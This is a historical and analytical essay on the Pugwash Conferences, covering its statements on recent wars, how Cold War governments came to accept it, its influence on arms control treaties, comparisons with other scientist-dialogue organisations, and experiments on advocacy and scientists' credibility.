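The comparison makes the Crimea clause look unnecessary, since Russian experts would join an appeal without it. The two texts are not quite equivalent, because the network's appeal did not call for the invasion to be reversed, and Duarte and Cotta-Ramusino may have thought they could call for that only if they included the clause. But they did not need to offer any settlement in the first week of a war. By October they had changed their position. In a new note, Pugwash (2022), they left out the settlement, described Russia's latest seizures as "annexation", and called the invasion unlawful. They added, "As was the invasion of Iraq in 2003." The reference to Iraq applied one legal standard to both powers, though a Ukrainian reader could take it for an excuse.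 The British group republished the note as Duarte and Cotta-Ramusino's *On ending the Ukraine conflict and reducing nuclear dangers*.

Pugwash has since become more willing to condemn, but has not done so evenly. After the Hiroshima conference, its Council deplored the return of "nuclear coercion" in the war in Ukraine without naming the country that had invaded (Pugwash, 2025). In March 2026 a new leadership expressed "unequivocal condemnation" of the American and Israeli attack on Iran and called it a "war of choice not necessity" (Pugwash, 2026). In 2022 the previous leadership had described Russia's invasion as a response to "perceived threats to its security".

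Different people wrote these texts about different wars, so the contrast does not prove a bias towards Moscow. But Pugwash explains on its website only that it issues statements on matters of "sufficient gravity", without saying how it apportions blame. Of the ten latest statements listed there in March 2026, five concerned Gaza or attacks on Iran and Venezuela, and none had Ukraine in its title. An American official who already suspected Pugwash of leaning against the West would find support in that list.

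### The price of each choice

Pugwash never endorsed Khrushchev's plan, so the first row of this table is a prediction. The other rows combine what happened with what each audience had reason to think.

| | Government whose conduct is at issue | Its rivals | Scientists | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse its plan | Moscow would have gained a useful quotation in 1959. | Washington would have had evidence of bias. | Many Americans would probably have stayed away. | Brief publicity, at the cost of looking partisan. |
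| Condemn its use of force | It may stop its scientists from attending. Russia did not do so after 2022. | They may approve, unless the text also makes concessions, as it did over Crimea. | Those who want a clear stand are satisfied, but colleagues in the accused country are exposed. | The position is clear, but readers will compare it with earlier ones. |
| Stay silent | It has no new reason to withdraw. Pugwash refused to rebuke China over Vietnam in 1979, and China returned in 1985. | They can treat silence as consent. | Talks continue, but people with strong views speak elsewhere, as Russell did. | There is little to quote, so critics can supply their own explanation. |

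Nikitin was still involved in Pugwash in 2025, when he and the American Steven Miller co-led the disarmament group at Hiroshima. This is the best evidence that Pugwash could call for an invasion to be reversed without losing its Russian participants, though it does not show how freely he spoke.

Leaving condemnation to national groups spreads the risk and lets a German group say what a joint leadership cannot, but it gives the Russian group the same freedom. On his television programme in December 2024, the Russian group's chairman, Mikhail Kovalchuk, interviewed Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, and the programme also included a presentation on the history of Pugwash, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *The "New World Reality" and the History of the Pugwash Movement* (2025). A viewer who did not know how loosely the groups were connected could easily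 have assumed that Pugwash and the Russian foreign ministry were on the same side.

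## Why did governments come to accept Pugwash, and did it influence them?

In late March 1960 Rabinowitch visited George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, and gave him what Kistiakowsky's diary calls "a hard sell" of the conferences. Kistiakowsky replied that he was "not at all sure" of their value. Within a year Jerome Wiesner, who had attended two of the conferences, had replaced him as science adviser.

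### From Moscow to the White House

The Soviet leadership had decided earlier. At first the Soviet foreign ministry much preferred organisations openly friendly to communism, as Matthew Evangelista writes in his commentary in Kraft and Sachse's volume, but Khrushchev overruled it after Szilard won him over. In October 1959 Topchiev proposed a Moscow conference to the Central Committee, calling it "politically advantageous for us", and the committee agreed. The organisers planned it for April 1960 and then for September, but it opened on 27 November, less than three weeks after Kennedy's election.

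The Soviet delegation was the largest yet. It included the director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, the chairman of the state committee on atomic energy, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Western visitors could therefore talk to people who ran Soviet weapons and nuclear programmes, as well as to academicians who might pass on a message. The Americans included Wiesner and Walt Rostow, an economist who soon became Kennedy's deputy national security adviser.

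Wiesner reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In 1987 he wrote that his Pugwash contacts had been "very important to me" in pursuing one. Kraft and Sachse think the Moscow conference was very important in changing minds in Washington and London. Officials there remained suspicious, but they began to see the meetings as useful and to send scientific advisers and strategists. British participants included Cockcroft and Solly Zuckerman, one of the government's most senior scientists.

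Official acceptance of Pugwash had limits. *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews of recent Pugwash history, reports that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the US arms control agency to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019).

British officials also wanted to use the meetings but did not quite trust them. The Foreign Office had once been wary of letting Cockcroft go to Moscow. In September 1963, before the Dubrovnik conference, it asked who the American delegates were and whether Washington planned to plant official views there. The British embassy answered that the Americans were "very relaxed" but hoped the scientists would drop disarmament for "non-controversial subjects" such as helping poorer countries to develop. Rubinson, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, concludes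 that both governments hoped to turn Pugwash into a pro-Western mouthpiece. The Foreign Office's questions support his conclusion, but the embassy's answer suggests that the Americans wanted to make Pugwash harmless more than they wanted to direct it.

### Reform or a change of government?

Pugwash's leaders could take some credit for the change. They had broken with Eaton, recruited people with links to governments, and spent much of their time on technical questions such as how to verify a test ban. But the change also coincided with a president taking office who valued scientific advice, at a time when both superpowers had reasons to limit the arms race.

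The timing of events in the United States does not distinguish between these explanations. The three American committee members published their letter about Eaton on 24 September 1960, Kennedy won the election on 8 November, and the Moscow conference opened nineteen days later. Other governments and later American policy provide a better test.

| Government | Pugwash's reforms | National leader | Response to Pugwash |
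|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1957–58 | Not yet begun | Khrushchev throughout | Sent delegations and approved private talks with Americans |
| United States, 1961 | Under way | Kennedy replaced Eisenhower | Made a Pugwash participant science adviser |
| Britain, 1960–63 | Under way | Harold Macmillan throughout | Moved from wariness to asking how to use the meetings |
| China, 1960–62 | Under way | Mao Zedong throughout | Stopped sending scientists |
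| United States, 1964–65 | In place | Johnson succeeded Kennedy | Withheld greetings and considered cutting funds |

The reforms cannot explain Soviet acceptance, which came first, and in Beijing they did more harm than good. They were not essential for reaching Washington either, because Wiesner had attended the Lac Beauport conference in 1958, while Eaton was still paying, and reported back at once to the president and his science advisory committee. Technical topics were not new in 1960, since nine of the first eleven conferences dealt with some aspect of a test ban.

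A shared interest in arms control might explain the British shift, since Macmillan had wanted a test ban for years. He was prime minister throughout, so a change of government in Britain cannot explain it. But British officials sometimes followed the American lead on Pugwash, so Kennedy's election may have affected British policy indirectly.

Neither explanation fits Johnson's presidency well. Pugwash had kept its reforms, and Johnson continued to pursue arms control, signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but his administration became less friendly towards Pugwash. Johnson refused to send greetings to the December 1965 conference in Addis Ababa, even though its subject, science in developing countries, was nearly the one Kennedy's officials had recommended. Feld complained to the State Department that the subject could hardly have been less controversial.

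In Washington, the people in office probably mattered more than anything Pugwash did to improve its reputation. Kennedy had an adviser who knew the Soviet participants and wanted a test ban, while Johnson had less use for scientists' advice on foreign policy and more official channels to Moscow. The reforms may still have helped by making it less risky for someone like Wiesner to attend. More Americans might have withdrawn from the Moscow conference if Eaton had still been running the publicity.

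### The test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as an opportunity for spying.

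At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed reducing the number of inspection visits by using sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". These would record tremors inside a country without foreign staff, so inspectors could concentrate on events that the records did not explain. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. Washington wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks stalled.

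The sealed stations are the best example of a Pugwash proposal appearing soon afterwards in a Soviet offer, but the treaty did not use them. The governments reached agreement by leaving out the underground tests that the stations would have monitored. An American government panel had considered unmanned stations in 1959, so the idea was not Pugwash's alone. Pugwash's contribution was probably to get Soviet scientists to put their names to the idea, which made it easier for Moscow to adopt.

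Wiesner also linked the conferences to the president. After Lac Beauport he told Eisenhower's advisers that "no amount of Soviet testing would reduce the value" of American weapons. His colleague Carl Kaysen called him "a driving force" behind efforts under Kennedy to get the negotiations moving. Rubinson considers these years the high point of Pugwash's political influence in the United States. But what Wiesner heard in Moscow did not reliably predict what the Soviet government would do. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, shortly before the September conference in Stowe, Vermont, and Rotblat recalled that this "cast a deep shadow" over the meeting.

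Kennedy and Khrushchev had other reasons to agree to the test ban treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and the public was alarmed about fallout. Evangelista argues in his commentary that scientists disagreed about its dangers, and that it was public outcry that made governments act. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, also carried messages between the two leaders from October 1962 until the treaty. Pugwash had hoped to build trust between the two sides, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, assured senators that the treaty was "not standing upon the foundation of trust".

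### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

There is stronger evidence that Pugwash influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. American arms control specialists thought such defences could be dangerous, even though they can save lives. They reasoned that neither side would attack if it expected a devastating reply. If one side built a defence that might block the reply, the other would build more missiles to get through it. This would speed up the arms race, and in a crisis each government would have more reason to fear a first strike.

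Soviet scientists did not at first accept the case against missile defences. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had directed Pentagon research, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented it at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the Americans had to work hard to persuade their Soviet counterparts. A smaller Soviet-American study group also took up the subject. Metta Spencer, a sociologist and member of Canadian Pugwash, recounts that the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov eventually came to oppose missile defences. Artsimovich sat on the Continuing Committee, and Millionshchikov led the Soviet group and was vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, so both men could take the argument to officials in Moscow.

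The idea probably travelled from American specialists to Soviet scientists and from them to the Soviet government. According to Kraft and Sachse's summary of his work, the political scientist Emanuel Adler called Pugwash a "switchboard" for making such connections. The term fits this case well, because the participants were passing on an argument first worked out elsewhere. Bernd Kubbig, who studied Pugwash's part in the treaty, described the scientists as "icebreakers". Kubbig (1998) finds that the conferences were historically important as a place to communicate, but also finds evidence of their limits in the sources.

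In 1972 Millionshchikov told the Soviet authorities that Pugwash had examined proposals later used in the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and agreements on biological weapons, the seabed and offensive missiles. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, finds "abundant evidence" for the claim about the ABM Treaty but knows of no independent proof for most of the others. Millionshchikov's list is itself weak evidence, because he was trying to justify continued government support for the Soviet group.

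In a comment on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of the ABM Treaty, its author argues that the Pugwash discussions, if they had any effect, were necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits. The author does not think they were necessary for the treaty itself, because the governments might have negotiated one anyway. Soviet leaders had also heard the case for limiting missile defences officially. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. Soviet policy changed later, perhaps because of the scientists' advice, but perhaps also because defences were expensive and the Americans might build better ones.

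### Why influence is hard to prove

To prove that Pugwash influenced a decision, a historian has to show that a participant picked up an idea there and passed it to an official, and that the official acted on it and would not have got it elsewhere. Documents rarely cover every step. Kraft and Sachse explain that Pugwash's leaders preferred to do sensitive business by word of mouth, partly because they knew spies might take an interest. Many government records on nuclear policy are still secret, and Pugwash's own papers are mostly arranged by country. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, also lists the conferences' privacy and the organisation's complex structure among the difficulties.

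Participants' memories fill some of the gaps but have their own weaknesses. Wiesner wrote his account of his Soviet contacts 24 years after the test ban, and had good reason to remember them as worthwhile. His career also shows how hard it can be to separate sources of advice. He belonged to both Pugwash and the president's science advisory committee, and the two usually wanted the same things. When he argued for a test ban in the White House, he could have been drawing on a conversation in Moscow, a classified briefing or his own judgement, and he may not have known which.

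The effect may also have been too gradual to appear in any single decision. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and long-standing participant, wrote in 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", but conceded that they had educated people, "some of whom are very important". An official who came to understand the Soviet position better at a conference might have used that knowledge for years without mentioning Pugwash in a memorandum.

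### The price of acceptance

Acceptance brought new pressures. Rabinowitch later recalled that when the American group asked the Ford Foundation to help pay for the Stowe conference, Ford's representatives wanted to replace him and his colleagues with more "reliable" leaders, such as Doty. The group kept its leaders, and Ford paid anyway. In 1962, when Pugwash was thinking of starting a journal, Wayland Young asked whether an American publisher would leave it "more likely to be open to political pressure".

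The presence of presidential advisers also drew criticism from the left. Eaton, who had a grievance, complained in 1966 that an "aggressively anti-communist" group of scientists, some with CIA connections, had grown with every conference. Pauling claimed, without evidence, that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the CIA in 1961. Even without secret payments, a Chinese official could conclude that Pugwash was close to Washington, because its participants included Wiesner, Rostow and Kissinger. The Americans had reasons not to hide such connections. According to Evangelista and colleagues, they at times kept in close touch with the White House partly to increase their standing with foreign colleagues.

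Pugwash's leaders did become more cautious because they wanted to keep Washington's approval. Before the 1965 conference in Venice, Rotblat expected the Soviet participants to want a statement on Vietnam. He did not object, but he asked Feld "whether it will not do too much damage to Pugwash" in the United States. Feld admitted afterwards that he had taken a more "establishment" line than usual because he thought people in Washington were treating the conference as a test. Despite this caution, the Venice statements angered the State Department, and a later conference in Nice called for a complete American withdrawal from Vietnam.

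Government acceptance may have had more effect on what the participants took for granted. Discussing Akira Kurosaki's research on Japanese Pugwash, Evangelista and colleagues describe a disagreement in the 1960s between the superpowers' delegates, who took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, and Japanese scientists, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The case against missile defences depended on deterrence, because it assumed that each side should remain able to destroy the other. Officials could use that argument, but it offered little to scientists whose country had suffered the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard had long argued for deterrence at Pugwash, so officials did not introduce the idea, but their interest probably helped it to prevail.

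In *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* (1987), Barnaby judged Pugwash by its more ambitious aim, complete nuclear disarmament. He wrote that this aim was "still totally unfulfilled" and that Pugwash had already begun to fade away.

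## Did other Cold War organisations with different structures fare better?

Pugwash was one of several bodies through which Soviet and Western scientists could meet. Four others had quite different structures: a small Soviet-American study group, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, an international research institute, and a federation of doctors with more than 100,000 members. They dealt with the same governments as Pugwash, sometimes through the same people, so their histories help to show which of Pugwash's troubles came from its structure.

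### A study group for two countries

American scientists began planning the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group in 1961. Paul Doty took it over in 1963, when the Ford Foundation agreed to pay for it. The group was based at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *RG XXI-B*, the Academy's archive guide, traces the group's history. Mikhail Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation. The first meeting, in Cambridge in June 1964, lasted two weeks and was off the record.

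The group never fully separated from Pugwash. *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), an American intelligence report that the National Security Council circulated, says that Millionshchikov tried to invite the Americans to Moscow in late 1966 but could not get permission, which he blamed on the growing war in Vietnam. Approval came the next year, "from the top", according to Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Pugwash interpreter who was probably reporting to the KGB. The Soviet side would pay with Pugwash funds, apparently to keep the Academy's name out of it, because Millionshchikov feared that China would use news of private talks with Americans as propaganda. The report was unevaluated intelligence, so it is weak evidence of his motives. If it is right, Pugwash was protecting Soviet scientists from the charge of being too close to Washington while its American members were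 still answering the charge of being too close to Moscow.

The group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. Doty told his hosts that the Americans had good official contacts and held views on the strategic balance close to their government's, but that they would speak as individuals and point out, when necessary, where they differed from it. This was a more exact promise than Rotblat's "representing nobody but ourselves". The American minutes, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), also record frank exchanges. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called Vietnam a great gulf between the two sides. When the Americans raised concerns about Soviet mobile missiles, he asked how these differed from the American missile submarines they had praised for years as a safe deterrent. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, replied that submarines were large enough to count while they were being built.

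Several people at the meeting had government roles. Henry Kissinger, one of the seven Americans, was a White House consultant. The Soviet observers, who sat at the back and did not speak, included a colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the Soviet speakers, appears in the American minutes as an academician from a Leningrad institute, but he was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry. This was an ideal audience for the Americans' case against missile defences, though they may not have known how official it was.

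In Washington, the intelligence report's cover note called the invitation a sign of interest but warned that it might be a "fishing expedition" before official talks. The group seems to have faced no public attack like Dodd's. It recruited no members and had no donor who gave interviews, so hardly anyone outside government had reason to notice it.

The group also had little to sustain it through disruptions. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the two sides did not meet again until October 1969, directly after the Pugwash conference in Sochi. Millionshchikov's death in 1973 delayed another meeting, and the Ford grant ran out after the last meeting, in August 1975. By then the two governments had been negotiating on strategic weapons for almost six years, so the group may have become less necessary.

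### The academies and Andrei Sakharov

The American and Soviet academies of sciences had exchanged visitors since 1959. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then became a leading dissident, was a foreign associate of the American academy. In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. The American academy's president, Philip Handler, called this "an act of deliberate bad will", as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*.

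In February the academy's council suspended all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. The first event affected was a conference on laser beams, according to the news report *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*. The council later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

But it let two kinds of contact continue. *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), an official history from the academies' National Research Council, explains that the academy's council left individual scientists to follow their own consciences about visits, and exempted arms control talks because it considered them so important. The academy set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in May 1980, three months after banning new initiatives with the Soviet academy, and proposed talks to Moscow that summer. The academy could therefore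 protest against Sakharov's treatment without giving up talks on nuclear war. A critic could reply that it had given up the laser conference and kept the meetings that Moscow probably valued more.

The Soviet leadership handled the new committee much as it had handled Pugwash. On 16 December 1980 the party's secretariat approved preliminary talks. It told the Soviet Academy to clear its delegation's membership and instructions with the foreign ministry, then submit them for confirmation. These papers are in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). In its letter to the party, the Academy reported that the Americans saw the talks as one way to restore the meetings they had broken off, and that the committee wanted to pass recommendations to governments without much publicity.

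The committee held its first full meeting in January 1982. That autumn a delegation of twelve, including Doty and Richard Garwin, spent three days in Moscow. Doty told The Harvard Crimson that he found his Soviet friends "very glum" (*Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control*, 1982). Both men had belonged to the earlier study group, so the talks had a new sponsor but some of the same participants.

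Critics also charged that exchanges between the academies helped Soviet spies. In 1982, a panel appointed by the American academy found that Moscow had sometimes assigned exchange visitors to collect information. It also found that open scientific contact accounted for an insignificant part of the military technology reaching the Soviet Union. The academy was judging its own programme, but publishing the damaging finding alongside the reassuring one gave doubters some reason to believe both.

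The suspension seems to have had little practical success. By 1985 Sakharov was still in Gorky, and the council had concluded that its links with the Soviet academy were too weak to influence human rights cases. It restored the full programme while he was still in exile. The Soviet academy then began to answer questions about persecuted scientists, though it usually gave little help. It would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than a tenth of the names on American lists.

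Mikhail Gorbachev decided to let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986, as Mervis reported in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*. In 1988 the president of the Soviet academy, beside his American counterpart, publicly admitted that his country's human rights record was unsatisfactory. The National Research Council regards this admission as probably the most significant direct result of the American academy's stand. That may be right, but the admission came three years after the suspension ended, under a leader who was already freeing prisoners. The suspension more clearly showed American scientists that their academy would give something up for a colleague.

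### An institute with dues and a Soviet chairman

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), at Laxenburg near Vienna, is a useful comparison because its founders structured it to keep either bloc from running it. It was not strictly a scientific dialogue organisation, because its founders kept it away from military questions. Its researchers worked on energy, food, pollution and other problems that advanced economies shared.

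The idea for IIASA came from Lyndon Johnson's White House in 1966. As Alan McDonald, who worked at IIASA, explains in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998), officials hoped that such "bridge-building" would help to soften the Soviet system. Johnson gave the negotiations to McGeorge Bundy, president of the Ford Foundation. Bundy toured European capitals in 1967, and in his written report he argued for the institute only on the value of its research, without mentioning the White House's motive. Suspicions of a hidden American purpose would therefore have been partly right. But the Soviet negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani, had his own reasons to join. Moscow wanted Western management methods and a higher standing for East Germany, and being the Soviet premier's son-in-law helped Gvishiani to get his way.

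Twelve national member organisations, most of them academies or similar bodies, founded IIASA in October 1972. The rules dealt with several of the problems that had troubled Pugwash:

- The United States and the Soviet Union each paid a third of the dues, and the other members shared the rest.
- The council had a Soviet chairman, and the institute had an American director. Voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto.
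- The members were formally non-governmental, so East Germans could join without West Germany recognising their state.
- The director hired the researchers, and the institute did no secret work. Publications carried a notice that the views were the authors' own.

The rules did not keep out intelligence officers. IIASA's first director, Howard Raiffa, assumed some of his staff had intelligence connections and chose to tolerate them. He kept no confidential files and never locked his office. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly watching their own compatriots. In 1981, the British magazine *Now!* accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, but resigned at once and went home to limit the damage.

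The Reagan administration had already decided to stop funding IIASA. In 1981 it cited other priorities, weak research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity, and the next year it added national security. Congress rejected the first three reasons and left the fourth to the president, but said "it is not clear that all the evidence has been fully evaluated". The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the classified documents and still wanted to remain in IIASA. On 20 March 1982 Reagan wrote to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, that Soviet and East European members were using IIASA to obtain techniques and data that the United States would not have shared with them directly. His letter, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis*, also mentions the espionage case and the oppression in Poland.

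The American member was an academy, not the government, so Reagan could withdraw the money but not the country's membership. The National Academy of Sciences left at the end of 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had housed Doty's study group, took its place the next day. It raised $1.15 million from private sources for 1983, or 57 per cent of its dues. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before. Moscow had also very nearly left, until Gvishiani organised lobbying that reached Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB.

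British membership ended after the Royal Society withdrew, citing the American decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research, a criticism it later retracted. The Fellowship of Engineering offered to replace it but could not find the money. The environmental writer Donella Meadows blamed Reagan for persuading Margaret Thatcher to end British participation. Whatever the cause, the British members were as legally free to stay as the Americans, but they had no one to fund their membership.

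Even a partial return to government funding was slow. In 1986 Congress provided $500,000 for IIASA projects, and the State Department would agree if the National Science Foundation guarded against Soviet abuses. An intelligence assessment warned that Soviet researchers might gain access to supercomputers there, and that IIASA's rules gave nobody the power to stop them. The rules that made IIASA fair to both sides therefore counted against it in Washington. The National Security Council rejected the grant in 1987, though later applications did better. In late 1989 officials decided that no security objection remained, and the government resumed full funding in 1992, according to the American Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

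### A federation of doctors

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) wanted the public attention that the study group had avoided. Two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov of Moscow, founded it with a few colleagues in Geneva in December 1980 and became its co-presidents. By 1985 it had about 135,000 members in national groups across some forty countries. The Western groups were funded mainly by subscriptions and donations, while the Soviet committee had the state's support.

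Chazov was Leonid Brezhnev's doctor, ran the hospitals that treated the Soviet leadership, and sat on the party's Central Committee. His position helped the federation reach people whom Western scientists could not. In June 1982 Soviet television showed three American and three Soviet doctors discussing for an hour the effects of a nuclear war and how little medicine could offer afterwards. Kraft and Sachse credit Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) with explaining how the federation, like Pugwash, created opportunities to influence communist leaders.

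To hold its members together, IPPNW kept to nuclear war and avoided human rights and the war in Afghanistan, which meant silence about Sakharov.

In October 1985 the federation won the Nobel Peace Prize. Critics soon drew attention to a 1973 letter in which Chazov and other members of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences had denounced Sakharov, who had won the same prize in 1975 and was in exile by 1985. Conservative politicians, including the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, protested to the Nobel committee. The committee did not change its decision, and its defenders pointed out that the prize was for the organisation, not for Chazov. Lown stood by Chazov, his co-president. At their press conference in Oslo, reporters were questioning Chazov about Sakharov when a Soviet journalist had a cardiac arrest. Lown, Chazov and other doctors helped to revive him, which gave reporters another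 story to cover.

The 1973 letter was good evidence that Chazov had put his name to a state campaign against a dissident, but much weaker evidence about IPPNW, which did not exist then and whose national groups were mostly outside Moscow's control. Critics had a somewhat better case over nuclear testing. In 1985 IPPNW called for a halt to all tests, and that summer Gorbachev announced one, which Reagan refused to join. But Lown had been urging a halt himself, so the doctors may have influenced Moscow rather than the other way round.

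The federation survived the dispute. It lost many members after the Cold War, but in 2007 it launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize ten years later.

### What structure can and cannot explain

| | Study group | Academies' committee | IIASA | IPPNW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | American scientists, with Millionshchikov | US academy, with a Soviet counterpart | Twelve national organisations, after a White House proposal | Lown, Chazov and colleagues |
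| Money | Ford Foundation, for the Americans | Raised by the academies | Dues, two-thirds from the superpowers | Members and donors, with state support in the Soviet Union |
| Members | A few invited specialists | Specialists chosen by each academy | National organisations | About 135,000 doctors |
| Accusation | A Soviet attempt to fish for information | Dealing with Sakharov's persecutors, and leaking technology through exchanges | Spying and one-sided benefits | Serving Moscow, and Chazov's letter |
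| Response | Stayed out of sight | Suspended other meetings and commissioned a review | Accused official resigned, and Americans raised private money | Kept to one subject and stood by Chazov |
| Outcome | Ended in 1975 | Had met 30 times by 2004 | Survived, and US funding returned | Won the Nobel Prize and continues |

Structure largely explains who could close each body down. The study group depended on one American grant, while IIASA had enough members to carry on when its largest Western contributor stopped paying in full. Pugwash's national groups gave it similar protection. But Britain's departure from IIASA shows that rules only make survival possible, and an organisation still needs someone to fund it.

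A federation that seeks publicity has to put its leaders in front of reporters, who will look into their pasts. This helps to explain why Chazov's letter caused such trouble. Forty members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had signed a similar letter against Sakharov in 1973, but the American academy's closed talks with the Soviet academy seem to have caused no comparable scandal.

No structure made Soviet participants independent of their government. The party had to approve them whether they were attending a closed meeting or a congress of doctors. Structure also can't explain why US support for IIASA changed, since the institute's basic rules stayed much the same while Nixon supported it, Reagan withdrew support and George Bush restored it.

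Working on harmless subjects did not protect an organisation either. IIASA avoided the subject of weapons but lost its American funding, while the academies' committee discussed nuclear arms throughout Reagan's presidency. This was probably because the committee's Soviet guests went home after a few days of conversation, whereas IIASA's stayed for months or years and used Western computers and data.

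## Do experiments show that funding and advocacy lower scientists' credibility?

Pugwash's leaders had to guess how outsiders would react to a donor's name or a political statement. Social scientists have since tested similar reactions by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same short text. If the groups rate the scientist differently, the cause must be either the text or chance.

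### Backing a policy and backing a candidate

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked American adults to read a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts promoting an interview he had given. In the mildest post, he reported a recent climate finding. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or backed a specific policy. The sample of 1,235 people was nationally representative, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

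One of the researchers explained in The Conversation that Wilson kept his credibility even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. He lost some only when he called for more nuclear plants, and the earth science magazine Eos described that loss as slight. Trust in the scientific community hardly changed. Many scientists took the study, published in 2017, as permission to speak up. But since Wilson lost credibility over only one of the two specific policies, readers were probably reacting to nuclear power more than to advocacy.

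Reading that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020 greatly lowered Trump supporters' trust in it. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Their trust in American scientists generally fell by 0.13 and 0.16 on the same two questions. Biden supporters trusted *Nature's* knowledge slightly more (0.11), but their view of its impartiality did not clearly change.

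A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. Zhang used a five-point scale, on which one standard deviation is often about one point. If that was true here, Trump supporters' average rating of *Nature*'s knowledge fell by about 0.85 of a point, for example from 3.5 to 2.65. Their average rating of American scientists' knowledge fell by only about 0.13 of a point, for example from 3.5 to 3.37.

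Zhang also offered participants articles about vaccines and new COVID-19 variants from several sources. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the visual design asked for *Nature's* articles, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement had almost no effect on participants' opinions of the two candidates.

### Why both results can be right

Zhang attributes the difference to Wilson having supported policies while *Nature* told people how to vote. This explanation draws on an earlier proposal by the climate scientist Simon Donner that the risk to credibility grows as scientists move from describing facts to urging political tactics. Kotcher and his colleagues did not test an openly partisan statement, and their participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Rabinowitch drew a similar line when he let Pugwash publish its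 own views on disarmament but would not endorse Khrushchev's plan.

Surprise probably mattered too. Few people would be shocked that a climate scientist wants climate action, but many did not expect a scientific journal to endorse a candidate. Before showing the message, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had made an endorsement. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This suggests that they were learning something new about the journal, not just annoyed at being reminded of politics.

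The experiments differed in other ways that make it hard to say how much each explanation contributes. Wilson was one person posting on Facebook, while *Nature* is an institution that many readers might take to represent science as a whole. Kotcher's participants also never saw the interview in which Wilson made his case. Whatever Wilson posted, conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, so part of the political distrust was there before he advocated anything.

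### Later experiments

*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) tested partisanship in individuals. It used real tweets to make profiles of invented academics neutral, moderately partisan or strongly partisan. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) tested advocacy on a much less contentious subject, replacing garden tiles with plants. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) and *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) studied protest.

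| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
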